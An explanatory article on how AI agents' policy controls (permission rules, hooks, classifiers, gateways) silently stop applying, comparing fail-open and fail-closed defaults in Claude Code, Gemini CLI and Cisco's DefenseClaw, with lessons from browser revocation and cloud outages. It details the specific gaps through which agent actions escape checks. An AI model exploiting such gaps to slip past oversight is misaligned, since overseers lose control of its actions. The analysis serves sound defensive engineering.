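# Silent under-enforcement: how AI agent policies stop applying without an error

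## What it means for a rule to lapse without an error

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as editing files, querying databases or sending email, and then carries them out. The model only produces text. To take an action, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (say, "send email") and gives details such as the recipient and message. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result as text. Everything the model takes into account at a given step, including its instructions and the conversation so far, has to fit into its context window, which holds a limited amount of text.

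An organisation's rules for its AI agents depend on two components to take effect. The checker compares an action with the rules and returns a verdict, and the executor, which carries out the action, should obey that verdict. Silent under-enforcement happens when a rule covers an action but nothing applies it, and no error, alert or refusal shows the omission.

Rules for an AI agent can be set in several places, which affects how strictly they are enforced. A rule in the prompt is an instruction that the model reads along with everything else, while a rule in a settings file is a line that the agent software enforces. Anthropic makes this distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code, where the software enforces permission rules and instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do. A rule can also be a hook, a program that the agent software runs at a set moment. For example,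 a hook that runs before each tool call can block the call. Guardrails are filters or classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. A gateway is a server between the agents and the services they use, where a company can refuse traffic centrally.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and catalogued 5,017 constraints on their model calls. Program code enforced 78% of them. But for 67% of the constraints that shape the request to the model, the model was only asked to comply, and no code checked that it had.

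### One rule, seven stages

Before a rule such as "never send email outside the company" can take effect, someone has to write it in a form that software can use. A system then has to store it, deliver it to the machine where the agent runs and load it into the session. When the agent tries to act, the software has to match the rule to the action and evaluate the action against it, and the executor has to carry out the decision. Each stage can fail without an error. Many of the examples come from Claude Code because Anthropic documents its edge cases in detail, not because there is evidence that its rules lapse more often than those of its rivals.

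A rule can lapse because of how it is written. If an agent sends mail through a tool that connects over MCP, a common standard for plugging outside tools into agents, an administrator might write a deny rule that names the mail tool and lists in parentheses the recipients to refuse. That form works for Claude Code's built-in tools, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code skips any such rule for an MCP tool if the rule is in a settings file. Claude Code lists the skipped rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts and in the output of a diagnostic command, but when a scheduled job runs unattended, nobody is there to see either.

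A correctly written rule can be saved in a file that no program reads. Companies can send Claude Code managed settings, which apply to all their users and which users cannot override. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, several teams may each keep their part of the policy in a separate file in a shared folder, but Claude Code ignores any file there whose name does not end in ".json". If the mail rule's file name ends in a stray ".txt", Claude Code will not apply the rule.

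A policy can fail to reach an agent even when no download fails. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, runs on Claude Code, but its sessions never fetch the policy a company sets in Anthropic's admin console, even when the user signs in with a company account. A mail rule set only in the console therefore never reaches Cowork, and there is no download error because Cowork never tries to download the policy.

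A rule can lapse more subtly during loading. A machine may receive one policy from the console and hold another in a file that the IT department placed there. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any settings and ignores most of what the others contain. If the mail rule is in the file and an administrator later saves an unrelated setting in the console, which ranks higher, the mail rule stops applying. Anthropic states that Claude Code shows no warning about the sources it skips. A user can see them by running the status command.

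Now suppose the company enforces the rule with a hook, which has to match the right tool. To cover every tool on a mail server, the hook's pattern must end in a wildcard. The server's name alone matches no tool, because Claude Code compares it as an exact string. Anthropic also warns about hooks that match only Bash, the Unix command shell. On Windows machines without the program Git Bash, Claude Code gives the agent PowerShell instead, so a hook that inspects Bash commands for outgoing mail never runs.

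A rule can lapse while the checker is evaluating an action, as Weng and colleagues found in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. An optional policy enforcer uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or cannot be parsed, the enforcer returns "allow". Five of its six possible exits allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the enforcer reported a failure, but neither acts because it returns an ordinary approval instead. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a cruder version of this problem. It prompts a model to approve a topic with "Yes" or "No" but rejects only replies that begin with a capitalised "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

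Finally, a rule can lapse because the agent doesn't obey the policy engine's decision. In the browser agent Skyvern, the same researchers found that the policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. If a mail rule failed this way, the policy engine would correctly reject an email and the agent would still send it.

### The definition and its neighbours

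Silent under-enforcement has three conditions. First, the organisation has a rule whose wording covers the action. Second, the action goes ahead but no verdict from that rule governs it, either because no checker compared the action with the rule or because the verdict never bound the executor. Third, nobody in a position to react receives an error, an alert or a refusal. A lapse is one action, or one period, in which the rule should have applied and did not. A lapse doesn't have to cause harm. If the agent sends a harmless message to a colleague while the mail rule is missing, that still counts as a lapse.

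Research on faulty tools uses "silent" in a closely related sense. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool response that has a success status but does not answer the request, with nothing in the response to mark the failure. Similarly, when an email goes out unchecked, its "sent" status is accurate but does not show that the check was missed.

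The definition excludes obvious outages. If the checker crashes and all outgoing mail stops, the company can see that something is wrong.

A badly written rule can also produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the rule treats every address on the company's domain as internal, and outside contractors have such addresses. The software applies the rule faithfully and documents still leave the firm. The MCP rule with parentheses is different because its meaning was right and the software discarded it. Missing facts can also lead to wrong verdicts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that the user approved and that look appropriate to the model, but that break company policy because the relevant facts are absent from the model's context. A checker missing the same facts can run properly and return the wrong answer, which is a serious defect but not a lapse, because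 the checker still reached a verdict.

A lapse is hardest to distinguish from a model reading a rule and disobeying it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this kind of disobedience in a simulated airline's customer service. The model had the airline's policy in its instructions, and the booking tools executed any well-formed request, including cancellations that the policy forbade. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without a tool error. An operator could not tell such a run from a lapse, but no check had lapsed, because the tools never checked the policy, and the model had the rule in front of it. When the researchers added simple programmed checks before each change to the database, the share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Those checks are useful because they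 do not depend on the model obeying the policy, though they can also fail at any of the seven stages.

A rule in a prompt can also lapse if it drops out of the context window, for instance when the software replaces an old conversation with a summary (compaction). The model then no longer has the rule, so breaking it isn't disobedience. Deliberate evasion, in which a person or a model tries to get around a control, is a different problem that needs different defences.

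### Two borderline cases

Claude Code has a borderline case of a rule lapsing without an error, because the only warning goes to a debug log. A skill, which is a packaged set of instructions for a task, can include its own hooks, such as one that vets every shell command. In one session, all the skills from one source can together register at most 1,024 hooks, and the patterns of those hooks can total at most 16,384 characters. A skill that pushes the total past either limit still runs, but without any of its hooks. The debug log names the skill, but only if someone started the session with debug logging on. Because the totals grow as the session invokes more skills, the same skill can keep its hooks in one session and lose them in the next.

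This lapse is silent by the definition because the record of it reaches only a person who already suspects something and repeats the session to look. If the company's monitoring software had watched for that line in the log and paged an engineer, the line would have been an alert. Two firms can therefore run the same agent software, and only the one that doesn't monitor for the line has silent under-enforcement.

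A rule is harder to classify when an administrator softens it from "never" to "ask first", so that a person has to approve the action. The software sometimes skips the request for approval. In Claude Code, for example, a user can turn on sandboxing, which makes the operating system restrict what shell commands can reach. Unless the user changes one default setting, sandboxed commands then run without a prompt, even if a rule requires one for every shell command. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for the prompt, though narrower rules, such as one that covers only uploads of code, still trigger one. A company that knows this and accepts it has replaced one control with another, but if it wrote the rule expecting prompts and never learned of the default, the rule has lapsed.

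People can also approve commands almost automatically. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure proves little by itself. A controlled study provides better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so engineers with something to lose may refuse more often. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be much higher than the measured one to be reassuring.

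The "ask first" rule was not under-enforced, because the prompt appeared and a person answered it. But if the company's written policy is still "never", each approved outside email is a lapse of that policy, and the log will show it as consent. By comparison, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The ones it let through fall outside the definition because they were wrong verdicts.

### What scale does

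Suppose each of the seven stages works 99.9% of the time and the stages fail independently. The chance that all seven work for an action is 0.999 to the seventh power, or about 0.993, so about 7,000 in every million actions go unchecked. To reduce that to one in a million, each stage could fail only about once in seven million actions.

Most of those 7,000 actions would break no rule, and the number that would depends on how often the agent attempts something forbidden. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, the added checks rejected at least one call in 83 of 250 trials with GPT-4o-mini, and in 43 of 250 with the stronger GPT-5.2. Those tasks are designed to provoke violations, and some of the rejections were mistaken, so office email should produce far fewer violations. If the agent made one forbidden attempt per thousand emails, the rule should have stopped about seven of the 7,000 unchecked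 ones.

Assuming that the seven stages fail independently barely understates the total number of failures, but it hides how they cluster. Independence gives 6,979 unchecked actions in a million, compared with 7,000 in the worst case, where no two stages ever fail on the same action. If all seven always failed together, the total would be 1,000. But a delivery fault that is present 0.1% of the time can be a single stretch of just under nine hours a year in which no employee's email is checked against the rule, rather than a thousand scattered misses.

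Central administration makes such clusters likely. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* advises limiting who may edit the console's policy, because a change applies to every user in the organisation. Clients pick up a saved change at their next start or within about an hour. If that change displaces the file that holds the mail rule, the rule stops applying on all the affected machines at nearly the same time. Failures of the Bash-only hook cluster by type of machine instead. The hook fails on every Windows computer of a certain kind and works everywhere else, quite possibly including the laptop where its author tested it.

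A lapsed rule is easy to miss. If a checker fails to stop an email it should have stopped, the email goes out, the agent reports success, and the user moves on to the next task. Only the recipient can see evidence of the error, and they have never heard of the rule. A sender whose email is wrongly blocked, however, knows within seconds and has every reason to complain. Almost all complaints are therefore about wrongly blocked emails, and an administrator who responds to them will tend to loosen the rules and hear that things have improved.

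Much of an agent's work is also hidden from people. In the systems Weng and colleagues studied, 71% of model outputs went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect. Reading the code alone doesn't show which checks are missing, so the researchers had to work out separately what each model call needed and compare that with what the code did. Code checked the call both before and after at 82% of the places where a program called a model. By the researchers' reconstruction, 5.3% of those places enforced everything they should.

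## Fail-open and fail-closed: what a control does when it has no answer

An executor that asks a checker about an action can get "allow", "deny", or no usable answer. The organisation's rules determine which of the first two it gets. Without a usable answer, the executor follows a default that its builder may have chosen or never thought about. A fail-open system lets the action go ahead, and a fail-closed system blocks it.

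| Result from the checker | Fail-open system | Fail-closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Action runs | Action runs |
| Deny | Action does not run | Action does not run |
| No usable verdict | Action runs | Action does not run |

Fail-open and fail-closed systems behave identically while the checker works, so watching a healthy system does not reveal which kind it is. Some products ask a person when the checker gives no verdict. That is a form of failing closed, as long as the action waits for the person's reply.

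### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A check on the rule against emailing outside the company can fail to produce a usable answer in four ways. The checker may compare an email with every rule and find none that applies. It may crash halfway, for example on an address containing a character its author never planned for. The executor may be unable to reach the checker because the network is down or a settings file gives the wrong path. Or the executor may receive a reply it cannot read, such as an empty string or a sentence where the program expected one word.

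When no rule matches, the checker is still working correctly, and the default-allow or default-deny setting determines the verdict. The choice between fail-open and fail-closed matters only when the checker crashes, is unreachable or sends an unreadable reply.

A default-deny system can therefore still fail open. Suppose a company lets its agent email only addresses at three partner firms. If the checker crashes and the executor sends any email the checker hasn't rejected, the agent can email anyone until somebody restarts the checker. An auditor who read the list of permitted addresses during the outage would still see a strict policy. A company could also combine a default-allow policy and a short list of forbidden addresses with a fail-closed executor. Most email would then go out on an ordinary day, but none would go out during an outage.

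The same control can also fail open in some cases and closed in others. One example is the topic gate in STORM, the article-writing system that treats a lowercase "no" as approval. In the code that Weng and colleagues reproduce, the gate rejects the topic if the model request causes an error, but approves it if the reply has an unexpected form. A reviewer who tested the gate only by disconnecting the model would conclude that it fails closed.

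### Two principles from 1975

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is mainly about default deny, despite its name. It bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so everyone starts with no access and the system grants it under stated conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

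Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for denying access by default also applies to broken checkers. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They applied the principle to a mechanism's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. For a checker, that suggests code that starts with the verdict set to "deny" and changes it in only one place, after reading a valid approval. A crash or a garbled reply then leaves the verdict at "deny", even if the programmer did not anticipate that failure.

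Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a checker is most likely to be unavailable. A fail-open control breaks the principle at those times. The two men were also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering earlier verdicts, because someone's authority may have changed since. An agent that reuses yesterday's "allow" while the checker is down may be following rules that the company has since replaced.

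Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review to make sure the resulting trouble is either accounted for or unimportant. This leaves room for failing open on purpose, as some companies do to keep their agents working through an outage.

### How Gemini CLI turned failures into approvals

A system that contains fail-closed code can still fail open. Gemini CLI's optional policy enforcer, for example, allows the tool call on five of its six return paths. The enforcer asks a model whether to allow the call, deny it, or let the user decide. Weng and colleagues found that the enforcer can deny a call only if the model's reply arrives and parses correctly. If the tool has no policy, the enforcer still asks the model but gives it an empty policy, which leaves the model little basis for denying the call.

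Two guards further along in Gemini CLI block a tool call when a checker throws an exception, an error signal that the calling code must handle. An engineer who reviewed either guard alone would find correct fail-closed code. But the enforcer catches its own exceptions and returns an ordinary "allow" instead, so the exceptions never reach the guards. The guards cannot detect the failure from the result either, because the "allow" returned after a network error is identical to the one returned after a real review.

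Suppose an agent with this design sends email and its model provider has a ten-minute outage. The control approves every email the agent sends during the outage. If the company logs only verdicts, the log will show those emails as permitted.

An error has to stay distinguishable from a verdict until it reaches the code that decides how to handle it. A checker can return a separate "no verdict" value, or throw an exception that nothing catches along the way. For software frameworks for building agents, Weng and colleagues recommend parsers that raise an error on bad input instead of falling back to free text. They also suggest that automatic code analysis could search for error handlers that return an approval. They found some form of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems they studied.

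Mistaking an error for a denial also causes problems, though they are easier to see. Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code can register a function that runs before each tool call. If the function takes too long, Claude Code blocks the call. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.210 Claude Code also told the model that the user had rejected the call. Unattended sessions then stopped and waited for user input, even though the user had not been asked about the call.

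### Exit codes in Claude Code hooks

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, with 1 the usual choice. Claude Code interprets exit codes from hooks differently. If a hook that runs before a tool call exits with 2, Claude Code blocks the call. If the hook exits with 0, the call proceeds unless the hook has also printed a denial in JSON, a structured text format. If the hook exits with any other code, including 1, Claude Code normally treats the result as an error in the hook and lets the call proceed.

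A mail hook that exits with 1 to mean "forbidden" therefore blocks nothing. Anthropic warns about this and says policy hooks should exit with 2. But even a correctly written hook can crash, or its path can be mistyped in the settings file. In either case the call normally goes ahead. Claude Code shows an error notice in the session's transcript, and Anthropic advises looking for it the first time a policy hook runs. If the hook failed later, during an overnight job, the same notice would appear, but nobody would be there to read it.

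From Claude Code version 2.1.295, administrators can change this default by adding `onFailure: "block"` to a hook that runs a command or contacts a web server. Claude Code then blocks the action if the hook cannot start, exits with a code other than 0 or 2, times out, gets an error from the web server or prints invalid JSON. Anthropic suggests testing this by naming a script that does not exist in the hook and asking the agent to list the files in a folder. Claude Code refuses to run the command if the hook has the setting; otherwise, the files appear.

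The `onFailure` setting helps only when Claude Code detects a failure, and under the documented rules, plain text from a command hook is not a failure. Suppose the mail hook prints a well-formed JSON denial, but the user's shell prints a greeting whenever it starts. The output now begins with the greeting, so Claude Code reads all of it as plain text and finds no denial. The exit code is 0, so `onFailure` has no effect, and the email moves on to any other checks the company has.

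A hook script can also lose a denial if it runs another command after the policy check. The shell returns the exit code of the last command, so if the check exits with 2 and a later upload of usage statistics exits with 0, Claude Code receives only the 0. Anthropic's example prevents this with an extra instruction that makes the script exit immediately with the check's code.

Some hooks cannot use the setting. If a hook calls a tool on an MCP server and the tool reports an error or the server is not connected, the action continues. Claude Code also ignores the setting on hooks that run when the agent is about to finish. Blocking at that point would make the agent keep working, and Anthropic reasons that the agent cannot repair a hook that will not run.

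On a Windows machine without Git Bash, some failing hooks block the tool call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Anthropic cautions that a guard written for PowerShell loses this protection once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. Installing a common programming tool can thus turn a fail-closed control into a fail-open one without any change to a policy file.

Permission rules in the settings file are a better choice than a hook for a restriction that must always hold. Claude Code applies them itself, so there is no separate program to crash or go missing. Anthropic recommends deny rules in managed settings for actions that must never run.

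### The same choice for developers

Anthropic's Agent SDK is a library for building agents on top of Claude Code. In the SDK, a hook can be a callback, which is a function in the developer's own program. If a callback crashes, returns badly formed output or returns nothing, it fails open by default, so the action goes ahead and the program receives a warning. But a callback that times out before a tool call fails closed and blocks the call.

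According to Anthropic (2026), callbacks gained the `onFailure: "block"` option on 3 November 2026. The SDK also fails closed when the installed version of Claude Code does not support the option. In that case, the agent stops with an error at startup and sends no prompt to the model.

The option does not help when a callback catches its own error and returns an empty object, which is the same mistake that Gemini CLI's enforcer makes. The SDK cannot detect the failure, because an empty object is also how a callback normally returns no decision. Anthropic therefore tells developers to let errors escape from a guard. In the same documentation, it tells them to catch errors inside hooks that make web requests, with an example that records each tool call on an outside server. That is sensible for logging, because a broken log server should not disturb the agent. But if a developer turns the logging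 example into a guard and keeps its error handling, the guard will fail open whatever the setting.

### When auto mode has no verdict

Anthropic made the opposite choice for its own checker. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions that the permission rules have not already settled. In many sessions this review runs on the server, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server gives no verdict. Causes Anthropic lists include a check that times out and a company proxy that cuts the response short. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, auto mode stops the agent's turn.

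The interface marks these denials with a note that the check "had no usable answer", while a real denial produces a line stating that the classifier denied the action. Anthropic explains that a user who wants the action after a real denial can add a rule or state the intention more clearly, but neither step helps when the check failed because of a broken connection.

The distinction also affects how auto mode counts blocked actions. It pauses and starts asking the user for permission after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses to process the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, so the classifier never judges the action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code counted these refusals as blocks until version 2.1.225 and gave the model the same message as for a real block. It now leaves them out of the count and tells the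 model that nobody has judged the action unsafe.

Claude Code behaves differently when the server does not review a session at all, which can happen if a company's gateway strips the review request out of the traffic. Claude Code can then send its own review requests to a classifier. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic removed this fallback for sessions with telemetry or feature flags turned off, including those behind a gateway. If the server cannot check a call in such a session, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call. Companies can restore the old classifier with an environment variable, and sessions that use Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms did not change. The earlier arrangement was not fail-open, since a classifier still reviewed the calls. The new one makes a gateway that interferes with reviews much harder to overlook, but it causes more interruptions.

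Auto mode fails open in one case. When a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, finishes its task, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads the report. Anthropic states that if the classifier is unavailable, the report still arrives, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The risk is lower here because auto mode has already checked the subagent's individual actions. But the note is only an instruction to a model, which may not follow it.

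### Separate settings for separate failures

DefenseClaw, a security product from Cisco, installs hooks in coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The hooks send prompts and tool calls to a gateway for inspection. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for when the hook cannot reach the gateway, which includes server errors, and another for when the gateway's reply is unusable, such as malformed JSON or a reply with no decision.

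Cisco's reasons for the split are practical. Restarting the gateway should not disable a developer's tools, whereas a nonsensical reply probably means that someone has misconfigured something and needs to know. By that logic one would expect the hooks to fail closed on nonsensical replies, but both settings are open by default. The hook prints a warning, and for a nonsensical reply it also adds an entry to a log file. The recommendations vary by type of deployment:

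| Deployment | Reply makes no sense | Gateway unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Open | Open |
| Automated build server | Open | Open |
| Production for a single customer, best effort | Open | Open |
| Production for a single customer, strict | Closed | Open |
| Regulated service with many customers | Closed | Closed |

In four of the five rows, including the one labelled "strict", tool calls run uninspected while the gateway is down. Only the regulated service blocks them. Cisco advises companies running such a service to have monitoring that alerts someone as soon as the gateway stops.

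An administrator can easily misread which mode is in force. DefenseClaw's configuration file can also contain an older `fail_mode` field for each agent, which defaults to "closed". The hook scripts never read this field. Someone checking that Claude Code's hooks fail closed could see "closed" in the file while the setting the scripts use is still open. Cisco documents this as a "foot-gun" and labels the old fields in its configuration editor.

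According to Cisco, an agent with both settings closed refuses to run when anything in DefenseClaw's pipeline is wrong. But the settings take effect inside the hook script. If someone deletes the script, Claude Code's own rule applies, and the tool call normally proceeds unless the hook has `onFailure: "block"`. Each component in a chain of checks needs its own fail-closed setting for when the component it calls fails.

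### The defaults side by side

| Control | Check crashes or is unreachable | Reply is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook (command or web server) | Action runs, with some exceptions on Windows | Action runs, with some exceptions on Windows |
| Agent SDK callback | Action runs after a crash | Action runs |
| Auto mode's server-side check | Action does not run | Action does not run |
| Gemini CLI policy enforcer | Action runs | Action runs |
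| DefenseClaw | Action runs | Action runs |

Only auto mode's server-side check blocks the action in both columns. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, Anthropic runs that check and can work to keep it available. It can't do the same for the scripts that customers write as hooks, and if those failed closed by default, one typo could stop all of a company's agents.

Vendors sometimes put enforcement ahead of availability. Anthropic also offers a gateway that companies can place between their developers and the models, partly to enforce spending caps. According to Anthropic, if the gateway cannot read its spending records, it blocks the request and reports "spend limit unavailable", which is different from the message for a cap that the user has reached. If a company uses both products with their default settings, an agent will stop when the gateway cannot read its spending records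 but continue when the hook that checks its email has crashed.

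## The argument for letting actions through when a check breaks

Most of the products compared above let an action run when its check breaks. The case for that default has four premises. Checks break more often than agents attempt something forbidden, so an action that arrives during a failure is probably legitimate. Blocking every action is certain to do harm, while letting them all through only might. Other protections will catch any forbidden action that gets through. Operators will notice the broken check and repair it.

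### The four premises

Google relies on the first premise for rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send per minute. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* advises services to accept every request while the limiting system is unavailable, because most customers should not reach their limits in normal operation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes a similar approach with its Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic across a group of servers. If every server fails its health check at once, the balancer sends traffic to all of them, because a broken check is a likely explanation and withholding traffic would not help if the servers were all down.

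But how often a check breaks determines only how often the choice matters, while which choice is better depends on how many of the unchecked actions are violations and how much harm each one does. A missed rate limit does little harm, since one customer gets more than a fair share of capacity for a while, so Google can decide based on frequency alone. A company whose agent emails contracts also has to consider the other two factors.

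Even when blocking an action is certain to cause harm, the harm may be small. A delayed email can still go out an hour later, but a leaked contract can't be recalled. The Coder Cafe, a software engineering newsletter, describes a service that approves disruptive actions such as rebooting a machine. If the service can't reach a system it depends on, it rejects the request, and the reboot waits. Some actions can't wait, though. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle* that denying access may no longer be a sufficient safe default for connected cars and planes. An agent moving a database can face a milder version of this problem, because blocking the fifth of six steps may leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

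Gatekeeper is a tool that checks changes to Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run a company's software). According to Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, it lets changes through by default when the check is unreachable and relies on another layer, a later audit, to find anything invalid. That is reasonable for a cluster, where a forbidden component usually stays in place until someone removes it. But an audit of outgoing email can only find a bad message after the recipient has it. Extra layers do help if they run at the same moment as the action. In November 2025 an email filter run by Cloudflare, a company that protects and relays web traffic, lost one of its sources of data on senders' reputations. It caught less spam, but Cloudflare (2025) observed no critical effect on customers.

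The premise that operators will notice is the weakest. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, the documentation of a small Kubernetes policy tool, explains that a misconfigured check that fails open is "silently absent", whereas one that fails closed breaks people's commands, so the operator finds out "within minutes instead of months". Defenders of failing open can reply that an alert would also inform the operator, without stopping anyone's work. Google, for example, tells services to log unexpected errors from its rate limiter. But Google Cloud's *Method*, which requires clients to fail open on four kinds of server error, also warns that Google may inject these errors so that no service comes to depend on the limiter. This keeps the fail-open path working, but it also means that an operator can't learn anything from a single error, so only an unusual rate of errors is worth an alert.

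### What each mistake costs

Let q be the chance that an unchecked action is a violation, L the loss from a violation, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Letting the action through costs qL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)B. Failing closed is therefore better when

qL > (1 − q)B

Suppose a forbidden email costs the company $50,000 and blocking a legitimate one costs $2 of the sender's time. If 1 in 10,000 unchecked emails is a violation, letting an email through costs $5 on average and blocking it costs just under $2, so the check should fail closed. At 1 in 100,000, letting it through costs only 50 cents on average, so the check should fail open. The break-even rate is B/(L + B), where L is the cost of a forbidden email and B is the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Here that is about 1 in 25,000. Few companies can know their violation rate to within a factor of ten,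 and in this example an error of that size can change which choice is better.

B also changes during an outage. Delaying an email by five minutes may do no harm, but a two-day delay can lose a customer.

The comparison also assumes that the fault lasts equally long either way. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss per email from failing open is a quarter of that from failing closed, but the total loss is greater if the fault goes unnoticed for more than four times as long as it would have if emails had stopped. If stopped emails would reveal the fault in "minutes instead of months", failing open would be far worse. On these figures, failing open makes sense only with an alert that reports the fault nearly as quickly as a user would report that emails had stopped.

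### When violations break the check

The relevant q is the rate of violations among actions that arrive while the check is broken, which may be higher than the usual rate. If a violation is ten times as likely as a legitimate action to break the check, q is about ten times the usual rate, as long as violations are rare. In the email example, that would raise q from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and make failing closed the better choice.

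Long or unusual inputs can make a check fail. In its troubleshooting advice for a policy engine that fails open, Styra lists policies that take too long to evaluate and suggests looking for ones that loop over very large datasets. For example, a mail check that scans attachments for client data might clear a two-line reply in milliseconds but run out of time on a spreadsheet of 40,000 customers. The email with that spreadsheet is also the one most likely to break the rule, and it would do the most harm if it leaked. An attachment in a format the check's author didn't plan for could also make the check fail. And anyone who wants to get past a check has a reason to make it fail.

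Web browsers had an extreme version of this problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, which can revoke it if, for example, someone steals the site's private key. Browsers used to ask the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid, and if no answer came, they accepted it anyway, a policy called soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, tested this with a proxy that made every revocation check fail. In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, he reported that Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem. Firefox's only response was to remove the mark it showed for a higher grade of certificate. Chrome on Windows and Mac showed the same warning it used for pages that mix secure and insecure content, which Langley suspected many people would ignore.

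Langley's main criticism was that the check failed when people needed it. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and anyone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared soft-fail to a seat belt that works 99% of the time but snaps in a crash. The checks also slowed browsing by a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

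Langley did not want browsers to fail closed either. As he explained in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), hotel Wi-Fi networks often have login pages that need certificates but block access to the certificate authority's servers, and an attacker could have disabled many websites by overloading one authority. Chrome dropped most of the checks and pushed a list of important revocations to browsers in advance. To defeat the list, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not only during the attack. Langley also favoured certificates that expire within days, which would remove the need for the check.

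GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* defends soft-fail on the grounds that not every attacker can block the check. Langley accepted that argument for signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program usually can't intercept the recipient's traffic, so even a soft-fail check makes the attack harder. An agent that breaks a rule by accident is closer to this attacker, because it has no particular control over the checker. Its oversized attachments can still break the check, but probably not every time.

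### Google and Cloudflare after their outages

Some failures, such as the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, have nothing to do with the actions that users attempt, so q should stay near its usual rate during them. The component that failed, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within policy and quota. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to code for extra quota checks that engineers had added two weeks earlier. That code never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and sent Service Control into a crash loop in every region.

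Customers of Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products saw more failed requests. BTW Media notes that infrastructure already running was not directly affected. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because restarting servers overloaded a database. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status system. Some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud, so they had no signal that anything was wrong. An alert about a broken check would fail the same way if it ran on the same infrastructure.

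Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when a check breaks, but did not specify which checks. A quota check that fails open may let some customers use too much capacity for an hour, but an authorisation check that fails open might let strangers reach a customer's data. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting*, services can choose whether to allow or reject requests by default when they cannot reach Service Control. Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it finished the promised work.

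Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with an oversized file. Its bot-management system scores requests on whether they look automated, using a list of traits that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. The list normally had about 60 traits, but a change to database permissions filled it with duplicates and pushed it past the system's hard limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that relays traffic, crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers' rules against bots blocked many real visitors. Most of Cloudflare's core traffic failed for about three hours, in the company's worst outage since 2019.

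Cloudflare moved towards failing open in stages. Its first list of remedies included a review of failure modes but didn't specify a preferred default. On 5 December, a second outage affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes after engineers switched off an internal testing tool. Cloudflare (2025) then described its hard-fail logic as "incorrectly applied" and promised that, if a file was corrupt, its software would either default to a known-good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. This is a better description, because the same hard-fail logic would be correct for some other checks. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, identifies two points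 at which the company's software should have let traffic through in November.

By spring 2026 Cloudflare had finished the work and adopted a more cautious approach. Its systems now try the last configuration that worked. If they have none, each product either fails open, as bot management does, or fails closed.

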